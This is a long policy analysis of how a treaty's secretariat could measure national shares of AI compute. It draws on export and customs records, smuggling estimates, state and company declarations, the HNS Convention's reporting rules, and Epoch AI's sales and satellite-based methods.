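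Proof of shipment doesn't show that the chips reached the stated destination. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted to be sure the servers didn't "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

Chips that arrive in a country also may not stay there. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted hardware equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. No court has established what happened to the other 50,000, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Whatever the explanation, import records alone would have given a figure more than 50% higher than the on-site count.

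Licences also cover only part of the trade. American companies need no licence to sell chips at home or to ship them to many allied countries. The rules for China have changed repeatedly since the first limits in 2022. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences for the Commerce Department, reviews sales to China of chips up to roughly the H200's level case by case. One condition is that these sales must not reduce supply to American customers, though the Institute for Progress points out that the rule gives no method for judging this. The rule left stricter treatment in place for faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series.

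The American export rule of January 2025, since dropped, would have produced records much closer to what the treaty needs. It would have limited each middle-tier country to a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s, at 15,840 per chip. To enforce the limit, US officials would have had to keep a running total for each country in a unit that converts directly into H100-equivalents. Chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, would not have counted towards that total.

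Most licence files are also secret. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and related information from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The department might agree to give a secretariat national totals that don't identify any exporter, but a treaty cannot rely on that if the United States hasn't joined. Outside analysts can't see the files either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate made without them, expresses the hope that the US government secretly has a credible figure of its own.

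Several proposals would add evidence from after the sale. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposes adding an AI chip notification requirement to the US export regulations. A location check would be more useful to the treaty than another record of sales, because it could show where a chip was on the reference date. It would still miss older chips without the mechanism and chips from makers outside US jurisdiction.

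Importing countries can also create records. Since 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin. Its customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in October 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The paperwork listed them as electric components. If the shipment had gone through, it would have appeared in neither the permit files nor the export statistics for servers, so comparing the two would not have revealed it.

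### Chips that don't cross a border

The stock formula has a separate term for domestic production because customs offices do not record it. Huawei sells its Ascend chips mainly in China. A finished chip that a Chinese factory delivers to a Chinese data centre does not appear in import statistics and needs no American export licence.

This omission has become more serious for China's figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia over the previous year as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Official Nvidia exports had paused, so trade records would have shown little new hardware arriving while China's stock continued to grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even a large error in estimating Huawei's output would therefore change the world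 total only slightly, but it could change China's total considerably.

Google's TPUs seem to be a similar case, since Google designs them in the United States and uses many of them there. TPUs that stay in the country never appear in American export-licence files. Epoch AI traces the silicon in the leading designers' AI chips to TSMC's factories, so TPUs from Taiwan should appear in American import statistics, mixed with other goods under the server and parts codes. If TSMC eventually makes and packages more of these chips at its American plants, those chips too will drop out of the import figures.

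Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in three months, but their computing power had doubled because the newer models were faster. Even an exact count of imported TPUs would have understated the growth in computing power unless customs also recorded the model. For domestic production, the secretariat would have to ask governments and manufacturers or use estimates based on chip sales.

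### The smuggling estimate and its method

Smuggled chips are the hardest flow to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate covers hardware in China and leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent, so it fits a treaty that assigns chips to the country where they are located.

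Epoch AI estimated the computing power smuggled into China in two ways. One calculation starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, equal to some 282,000 H100s. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of this computing power. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

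The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, and a typical range of 204 to 12,000 chips each. For 2025 it widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers, because less reporting was available. The researchers then added an allowance for buyers who arrange imports themselves, and reached a median of 700,000 chips. Both calculations use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain input many times. The researchers averaged the draws from the two calculations, giving more weight to the first.

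Averaging the two estimates made the final range narrower than either original range. This would be a real gain in accuracy if the methods used separate evidence, but they rely on several of the same cases. The share of smuggling that investigators detect affects the estimate even more, and no data on chip smuggling show what it is. Epoch AI gives the upper end of that share as 80% in its main text and 60% in a note. The bottom of the final range, 290,000, is not a guaranteed minimum, because many of the allegations remain unproven.

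Other estimates offer only limited confirmation of Epoch AI's because the studies are not independent. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range, but built on an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security that also inspired Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market.

### How smuggling changes the shares

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough calculation of China's share of world compute. The nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, so that stock is about 1.2 million. The world total at the end of 2025, measured by chip sales, was about 20 million. That total already includes the smuggled chips because chipmakers sold them to someone. Counting them in China's stock must therefore reduce another country's stock by the same amount and leave the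 world total unchanged.

The last column below shows the effect on a treaty if states other than China have ratified and appear to hold exactly 60% of the world's compute, and if their accounts still include all the smuggled chips.

| Smuggled to China (H100-equivalents) | China's stock | China's share | Ratifying states' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 million | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | 7.5% | 58.6% |
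| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 9.3% | 56.7% |
| 1.6 million | 2.80 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |

China's share nearly doubles between the low and high estimates. Epoch AI's customs-based figure of about 10%, produced by a different method, falls within this range. The ratifying states would meet a 60% threshold only in the first row, but that result depends on which states the chips were originally counted in. If they were counted in other non-ratifying states, moving them to China would leave the ratifying states at 60%. If China had ratified and the states that lost the chips had not, the correction would raise the ratifying states' share.

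Adding 660,000 to China's stock without subtracting it elsewhere would raise the world total to 20.66 million and make the ratifying states' share appear to be 58.1%, when the correct figure in this example is 56.7%. To make the subtraction, a secretariat needs an estimate of how many chips left each country, which the national total for China doesn't provide. The Malaysian trade gap offers a starting point for one route, but the secretariat should not add it to the 660,000, because some of the $3.2 billion gap probably represents chips already included in that figure.

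## Declarations by states and reports from cloud companies

A government can require companies that run data centres to report their chip inventories. It can then add up the results and send the secretariat an official declaration of its installed stock. The companies' inventories show how many chips were running on the reference date, which trade records can't show. They also include chips that never cross a border, about which trade records reveal little.

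### What a declaration should contain

A useful declaration lists each site and gives the source of each figure. The formula needs only a national total, but nobody could check a total declared on its own. The table below is an invented example for a small country, using the conversion weights from the counting rules.

| Site | Owner | Chip | Installed | Weight | H100-equivalents | Source of the count |
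|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | American cloud company | Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 2.5 | 100,000 | Company inventory |
| A | American cloud company | H100 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | Company inventory |
| B | Local telecoms company | Ascend 910B | 10,000 | 0.35 | 3,500 | Purchase records |
| C | University | H100 | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | Estimate from electricity use |

The total is 125,000 H100-equivalents. A 20% error in the estimate for the university would change the total by 300 units, or about 0.2%. A site missing from the list could change it far more, so the declaration should also explain how the government looked for sites, for example by checking large grid connections and building permits.

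Each row also needs a date. If the American company counted its chips on 15 January for a reference date of 31 December, it has to subtract any that it installed in between. The owner's name lets the secretariat compare the row with the company's own worldwide report, and the site's power supply lets it check whether the site could run the declared number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 15 million H100-equivalents draw about 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts each, so Site A would need about 80 megawatts and could not run that many chips on a 20-megawatt connection.

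### Collecting figures from operators

The 2010 HNS Convention sets up compensation for accidents involving hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) carried by sea. It enters into force only when the states that have joined receive enough of this cargo. Before the treaty was in force, states preparing to join therefore had to build a system for reporting how much their ports and terminals take in.

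The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is the convention's depositary. IMO's *Guidelines on reporting of HNS contributing cargo* (2018) advise governments to pass reporting rules before they ratify. The company that physically receives the cargo reports it, even when acting for another company, because the other company may be based in a country outside the treaty. The guidelines also suggest that governments set their national reporting limit for most cargo at 15,000 tonnes a year, below the convention's 20,000, to help them find companies that are near the convention's limit and may exceed it later.

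Most of this would work for AI chips. If the treaty counted sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents, a government could ask for reports from sites with 750 or more, so that it already knew about those likely to pass 1,000 before the reference date. The treaty could also copy the "nil declaration", a form for states that have nothing to report. Without it, the secretariat couldn't tell a state with no large sites from one that had not answered.

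The rule on who reports would need to change. A port terminal can measure the cargo it unloads, but the owner of a data-centre building may not know what is in its tenants' servers. In a colocation data centre, the landlord provides space, power and cooling, and customers install their own hardware. A government would therefore need the landlord to list its tenants and the power each one rents, and each tenant to report its chips by model and number. It could then check the landlord's list for tenants that had not reported.

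### The European Union's data-centre database

The European Union already collects annual reports from individual data centres under its Energy Efficiency Directive. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the detailed rules and covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment. A site of that size could run about 750 H100-equivalents if it contained nothing else, so the threshold is low enough for a treaty that counts national shares.

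Operators must report the site's location, its owner and operator, and the month it started running. They also report its electricity use, the power demand of its IT equipment and the capacity of its servers on 31 December. National governments can see the figures for every site on their territory, while the public sees only national and EU totals. An EU government preparing a declaration would therefore start with a partial list of sites and owners.

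The list doesn't give the number of AI chips. Its measure of server capacity comes from a standard test called SERT, and the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and certification company, describes the relevant parts of the test as tasks for ordinary processors (CPUs). A server with eight H100s would probably be scored on its CPUs alone. Operators also have to report server capacity only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry association. This cutoff excludes a smaller share of AI chips than of other hardware, because so many AI chips are new.

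Power demand can't replace a chip count either. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* puts the EU's data-centre capacity at 12 gigawatts in 2025. Fifteen million H100-equivalents would draw less, about 10 gigawatts, but Europe has only a small part of the world's AI chips, so most of its data-centre capacity must serve other purposes.

Only a minority of data centres sent data in the first round of reporting, and some member states sent none, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Some sites reported that their IT equipment used more electricity than the whole building, which is impossible. Colocation was a major obstacle, and it mainly affected IT data, according to Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, a German research organisation. He expects participation and data quality to improve in later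 rounds.

Definitions caused errors too. The Uptime Institute found that Equinix, a large colocation company, asked its tenants for server performance per watt when the rules required performance. A similar mistake in a chip declaration, such as counting each package of two GPUs as one GPU, would halve a site's figure. Confidentiality concerns affected the second round, which covered 2024, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

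The reporting rules remain in force, and the European Commission wants to extend them. In July 2026 it published a revised draft that would add a sustainability label for each data centre. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the first labels would be due by August 2027 if the draft becomes law. Sites that support defence and civil protection would be exempt. By the end of 2028, the Commission would also consider whether to require audits of some of the reported data.

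The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act*, published in June 2026, would introduce EU-level monitoring of computing capacity, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. It is not yet law. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) describes the draft report that two members of the Parliament presented in November, which is not the Parliament's final position.

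The simplest change for a treaty would be to add accelerator models and quantities to the form that operators already fill in. Governments would still have to get answers from tenants and add any exempt military sites themselves.

### American and Chinese figures

The United States nearly had a register of its largest AI clusters. An October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any cluster that had fast internal networking and could perform more than 100 billion billion operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

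That limit equals about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 100,000 in 16-bit arithmetic. The register would therefore have covered the biggest sites and missed many clusters that matter to a national total. The Commerce Department also proposed a rule in January 2024 that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. A treaty that assigned chips to the user's country would need such records, but one that counted chips by location would have less use for them.

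China's government publishes national totals for computing power. Its industry ministry put "intelligent" computing power, the category that includes AI chips, at 788 exaflops in mid-2025. This equals about 800,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 400,000 if it refers to 8-bit. It is implausible that the figure refers to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs only about 67 trillion operations per second, because the total would then equal nearly 12 million H100s, more than half of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

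The 16-bit reading gives a figure of the same order of magnitude as an outside estimate. Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share of world AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, which is a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. But the two figures differ in date and coverage, since Epoch AI counted chips by owner and left out smuggled ones. The secretariat could not resolve such differences from a total in exaflops, so China would have to give it the number of each chip model and let it apply the treaty's weights.

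### Reports from the largest companies

A few companies could supply most of the data. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute (about 14 million H100-equivalents) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If each company reported its chips by model and country, the secretariat could locate most of the world's stock from five documents.

Epoch AI estimated that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these came from its own TPUs, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans about 7% of the world total, so a precise figure from Google would remove more uncertainty than exact declarations from dozens of small states.

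The secretariat should ask companies to report the chips they own and avoid adding reports from the companies that rent those chips. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. If OpenAI and these companies both reported the chips OpenAI rents, the secretariat would count them twice.

A government that relied on these reports would give up some control over the figure it declares. Suppose American companies own 90% of a country's AI chips. If their figures are wrong, the country's declaration will be wrong too, and its officials would have no records of their own to prove the error. The companies also have an interest in the outcome, because the treaty might limit what they can do with their hardware. And if the United States has not ratified, it might restrict what American companies disclose about foreign sites.

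Company reports also leave out some hardware, such as university clusters, military systems and smuggled chips. Relying on them would undercount a state with many of these more than a state whose chips nearly all belong to the five companies, which would distort states' shares of total compute.

The host government can depend less on the cloud company's report because the data centers are on its territory. It can require the local operator to file the same inventory with a national authority, and it can send officials to count the chips in a sample of servers. Comparing the inventory with the company's worldwide report would catch copying errors and chips listed in the wrong country. Only the sample count would provide independent confirmation, because the inventory and the worldwide report both come from the same company's records.

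### Incentives to overstate or understate

Errors in declarations may be deliberate. A state's incentive to overstate or understate its compute depends on whether it has ratified the treaty and whether it wants the treaty to take effect.

| | Wants the treaty to take effect | Wants to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Has ratified | Overstate | Understate |
| Has not ratified | Understate | Overstate |

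A state might ratify the treaty and then, after a change of government, want to prevent it from taking effect. A state that has not ratified might want the treaty to take effect because it would limit that state's rivals.

Suppose the threshold is 60%, the ratifying states hold 11.5 million units and the others hold 8 million. The ratifying states' share is then 59%. They could reach the threshold by declaring 500,000 units that don't exist. A non-ratifying state could produce the same result by hiding about 333,000 of its own. Reviewers therefore have reason to check whether non-ratifying states are hiding hardware, as well as whether ratifying states are overstating theirs.

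Other obligations based on declared stock can strengthen or offset these incentives. If the treaty later let each party keep 120% of its declared stock, a state with 1 million units could raise its limit from 1.2 million to 1.44 million by declaring 1.2 million. A ratifying state that wanted the treaty to start would then have two reasons to overstate. If the treaty charged its running costs in proportion to declared stock, overstating would cost money, though probably too little to influence a large government. Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by using the declaration only for entry into force and basing later limits on a new inventory.

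Under the HNS Convention, companies that receive the cargo it covers will pay for accidents in proportion to the quantities they receive, according to IMO's *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018). Before the convention enters into force, a state has to report only national totals. Afterwards, it must name each company liable to pay and report the quantity that company received, starting with the year before the convention takes effect. A state that had inflated its earlier total would have to explain why the companies' figures added up to so much less.

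The superintelligence draft requires a full inventory of clusters within 120 days after entry into force, which could expose false declarations in a similar way. But the treaty would already be binding by then, so the final clauses would have to specify in advance whether a false declaration could undo entry into force or only lead to penalties for the state that made it.

### Making data a condition of ratification

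A state does not have to give the secretariat a declaration before the treaty binds it, unless it has separately agreed to do so. The secretariat can ask, as the UN Environment Programme did in 1988 for the Montreal Protocol, but states can ignore the request.

The original HNS Convention, adopted in 1996, never entered into force. IMO lists three main obstacles that the 2010 Protocol, which amends the convention, had to remove. The first was the burden of reporting a huge range of packaged goods, which the Protocol dropped from the count. The second concerned who should pay for cargoes of liquefied natural gas. The third was that states did not submit their cargo reports, either when they ratified the convention or in later years.

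Article 20 of the Protocol, as reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, requires a state to submit its cargo totals for the previous calendar year with its instrument of ratification, and the depositary must refuse an instrument without them. The state must then send new totals by 31 May every year until the Protocol enters into force for it. If it fails to do so, it stops being a contracting state until it sends the missing data.

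Making disclosure a condition of ratification solves the legal problem because it doesn't impose a duty on states outside the treaty. A government may withhold its figures, but it can't ratify while it does so. The condition also prevents a group of states from ratifying first and leaving the depositary to search for their data later.

Article 21 sets the conditions for entry into force. At least 12 states must join, including four that each have a merchant fleet of at least 2 million gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. In the previous year, companies in the joining states must also have received at least 40 million tonnes of cargo that counts towards the convention's general account, which leaves out most oil and gas. The Netherlands reported 96 million tonnes for the oil account in 2025, but none of this counted towards the 40 million.

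The clause has now worked. Eight states had joined by 2025, and they reported about 22.2 million tonnes of contributing cargo for 2024, according to HNS Convention's *IMO publishes Circular confirming 2024 HNS contributing cargo reports* (2025). On 14 April 2026, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden deposited their instruments together. IMO's *Protocol of 2010 to the International Convention on Liability and Compensation* (2026), the depositary's notice to other states, includes their cargo data for 2025, which total 27.8 million tonnes.

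There were now 12 states, and nine had large enough fleets. The two cargo totals add up to about 50 million tonnes, well above the requirement. But the totals were for different years, and the IMO did not declare the condition met in April. IOPC Funds' *Status of the 2010 HNS Convention* (2026), a note from the organisation preparing the new compensation fund, explained that the other eight states still had to report for 2025.

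Their reports were complete by 29 May. The convention's official website, HNS Convention (2026), gives a combined total of 49,484,117 tonnes. The earlier eight states must therefore have reported about 21.6 million tonnes, 2% less than the year before. The convention will enter into force on 29 November 2027, after an 18-month wait. Finland has since become the thirteenth state to join.

The IMO's notice also shows that a depositary can use different sources for different conditions. The IMO took the size of each state's fleet from S&P Global, a commercial data company, and the cargo totals from the states. The combined cargo total exceeded the 40-million-tonne threshold by almost a quarter, so small errors could not have changed the result. A compute treaty might pass its threshold by a much smaller margin.

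The depositary receives very little information for checking the cargo data. IMO notes that before entry into force a state has to report only a total for each account, although it needs figures from individual companies to calculate that total. A compute treaty should require the site-by-site declaration or give reviewers access to it, with protection for company secrets. The reporting requirement may also slow ratification, because governments have to collect data first. The Protocol took 16 years to meet its conditions, though this requirement was not necessarily the main cause.

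### Adapting the HNS rule to a share

The HNS Convention's threshold is a fixed quantity, so the IMO needs no data from states that have not joined. A compute treaty whose threshold is a share would need such data, but requiring a declaration with each ratification would give the secretariat only the ratifying states' stock (R), not everyone else's (N).

The secretariat could avoid part of this problem by estimating the world total from chipmakers' sales and dividing R by it, so it wouldn't need a separate figure for every other state. It would still have to subtract chips that were not yet running or had been retired, because the declarations cover only installed chips. If the estimated world total were 20 million units and the threshold were 60%, the ratifying states' declarations would have to add up to 12 million. If the true total were 22 million, they would have to add up to 13.2 million.

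Under the HNS rule, the secretariat would stop treating a state as a ratifying state if it failed to send a required update. The secretariat should still count that state's chips in the world total. Suppose that the ratifying states hold 12.4 million of 20 million units, or 62%, and that one of them, with 600,000 units, misses an update. The correct share would then be 11.8 of 20 million, or 59%. If the secretariat also removed the state's chips from the world total, the share would be 11.8 of 19.4 million, or 61%, and the treaty would wrongly pass a 60% threshold.

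With a fixed reference date, most states would need to send only one declaration. A state that ratified before the reference date could provide a preliminary figure with its instrument and a final one within, say, 90 days after that date. The HNS Convention needs annual updates until it enters into force because its threshold refers to the previous calendar year.

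## Independent estimates of AI compute

Even if every ratifying state declared its compute fully and accurately, the secretariat would still need a figure for the rest of the world. Research organisations and market analysts already produce such estimates without government cooperation. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes as a nonprofit.

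Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing chipmakers' revenue by the price of a chip. It also finds data centres in satellite images and works out how many chips their power supply could run. The sales data give a fairly complete world total but don't show where the chips are. The satellite data do, but they leave out much of the world's stock.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales dataset covers six chip designers. For Nvidia, the largest, the calculation for each chip model is:

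number of chips = revenue from AI computing × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia publishes the revenue every quarter. It came to $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI infers each chip model's share mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts. For 2024, it prices an H100 or H200 at $25,000 to $32,000.

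In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that outside China the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. At about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell, the model's undercount of 460,000 Blackwells equals 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 6% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Its overcount of 300,000 Hoppers offsets only about a quarter of that. Huang's slide listed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so anyone who missed the small print would have doubled the number.

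The evidence for other designers varies. Amazon has disclosed how many of its Trainium2 chips it has received, and Epoch AI takes Huawei's output from other analysts. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reported sales of 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other devices and counts each of the rest as 0.26 H100s, for a total of about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves out several designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, and thinks their chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

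### Google's TPUs, step by step

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it owns. It buys them from Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI hardware, so Epoch AI starts its estimate from that revenue. The figures below are for 2025.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking | about $20 billion |
| Part that comes from custom AI chips (65%) | about $13 billion |
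| Part of that paid by Google (about 90%) | about $12 billion |

The next step is the price of a TPU, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI adds up the estimated cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Epoch AI puts the median price at $4,100 for the v6e, $6,000 for the v5p and $12,000 for the powerful v7. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on one version, it could have bought 1 million v7s or 2.9 million v6es. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate how much of each version Broadcom made in each quarter, using product launches, industry reports and conversations with experts. The *Methodology* for its ownership dataset puts the total at roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025.

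Finally, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each version by that version's weight, such as 2.3 H100s for a v7, and adds up the results across years. This gives the total of almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The range comes from Monte Carlo simulation, as in the smuggling estimate. Its ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

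Changing one input, such as the profit margin, can change the estimate. Suppose a v7 costs $5,000 to make. At a 50% margin, it sells for $10,000, and $12 billion buys 1.2 million chips. At a 65% margin, it sells for about $14,300, and the same money buys 840,000. Epoch AI considers both margins plausible.

The published range reflects only the doubts that the researchers built into the model. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in late January 2026, three weeks after the dataset came out, Epoch raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. Experts had told the researchers that Google moves to new versions faster than they had assumed, so more of the chips were powerful ones. If the old model were too low by the same proportion today, it would put the stock at about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which is below the current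 range.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips among owners by starting with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to split that half between companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's total revenue at 19%, which Epoch AI converts to about 21% of data-centre revenue because Microsoft presumably doesn't buy Nvidia's gaming chips.

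The biggest customers get discounts, so their share of revenue is slightly lower than their share of chips. If they buy half the chips and pay $90 for what costs others $100, the average price is $95, and they receive about 6% more chips than their spending would buy at that price (95 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.06). Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3% to 6% for this reason.

Epoch AI attributes all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. That rule is already out of date for TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom, with about 600,000 v7s (1.4 million H100-equivalents) planned for delivery in 2026. Epoch AI counts the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market as Chinese-owned and estimates smuggled chips separately.

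About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot list individually. This gap matters most for middle-sized states. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build up the capacity of countries other than the United States. It said these customers were mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The ownership data include no separate total for any of those countries.

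The dataset on users covers five AI developers and depends on even less evidence. Only OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity over time, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. If a treaty assigned chips to the user's country, its parties would also have to decide whether DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, counts as British or American.

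### Finding data centres from satellite images

Large AI data centres produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outside the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre hub, researchers look for this equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They often learn the approximate location from news reports. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

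They then count the cooling units and their fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products estimates how much heat each unit can remove, which leads to the power that the servers and network equipment can use, known as IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Permits provide a check on the model's estimates. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit.

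Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. This is a weaker test than an independent comparison would be, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. They estimate that 80% of their figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that only doubled the figure might have been harder to spot.

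The method also works better in some countries than in others. American local governments put many permits online, while other countries may publish few or none. In China, substations are often indoors. Even in the United States, Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Satellite images have still been useful in China. In an estimate published in November 2026, Epoch AI put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

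### From megawatts to chips

Suppose an image shows 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. The site's IT power is then 60 × 2 ÷ 1.2, or 100 megawatts.

The number of chips the site can run depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of the servers and network. Epoch AI uses 1,472 watts for an H100, 2,080 for Nvidia's B200 and about 1,700 for a TPUv7. If the site contains only B200s, it can run about 48,000 of them. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, so the total is 120,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the same calculation for other chips, and for a power estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

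| Chip | 71 megawatts | 100 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,000 | 68,000 | 95,000 |
| B200 | 86,000 | 120,000 | 168,000 |
| TPUv7 | 97,000 | 135,000 | 189,000 |

Mistaking H100s for TPUv7s would double the result, and the highest power estimate is also about twice the lowest. Given both uncertainties, the site could hold anywhere from 49,000 to 189,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI usually guesses the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. This is easier for Google than for a little-known cloud company whose purchases nobody reports.

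Real sites can differ from this calculation. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimates 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100-equivalents, or 864 per megawatt. The B200 row above implies 1,200 per megawatt, which would give Abilene about 709,000. Unfilled racks or a more cautious assumption about the chips could explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, a low ratio that probably reflects the older TPUs there.

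A secretariat that estimated capacity from electricity bills would also need to correct for idle time and maintenance. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, these typically keep average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, so treating consumption as capacity would miss 20% to 40% of the chips.

Power-based estimates also depend on which equipment the power figure includes. The 670 watts per H100-equivalent used earlier to check a sample declaration appears to cover only the chips. Epoch AI says a data centre's total draw is roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Site A in that declaration would need about 120 megawatts of IT power instead of 80. Reviewers using the lower number could accept a declaration of more compute than the site can power.

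### How much the datasets cover

The data-centre hub has grown from 13 sites in late 2025 to 99. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of deployed compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%.

Epoch AI's older list of clusters covers less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that the list captured 10–20% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers as of March 2025.

| Dataset | What it counts | Share of world AI compute covered | Shows location? |
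|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Chips delivered | Probably over 90% | No |
| Owners | The same chips, by company | About the same, but many owners are unnamed | No |
| Users | Chips used by five AI developers | Probably under half | No |
| Data-centre hub | Chips at large sites | 45% (30–78%) | Yes |
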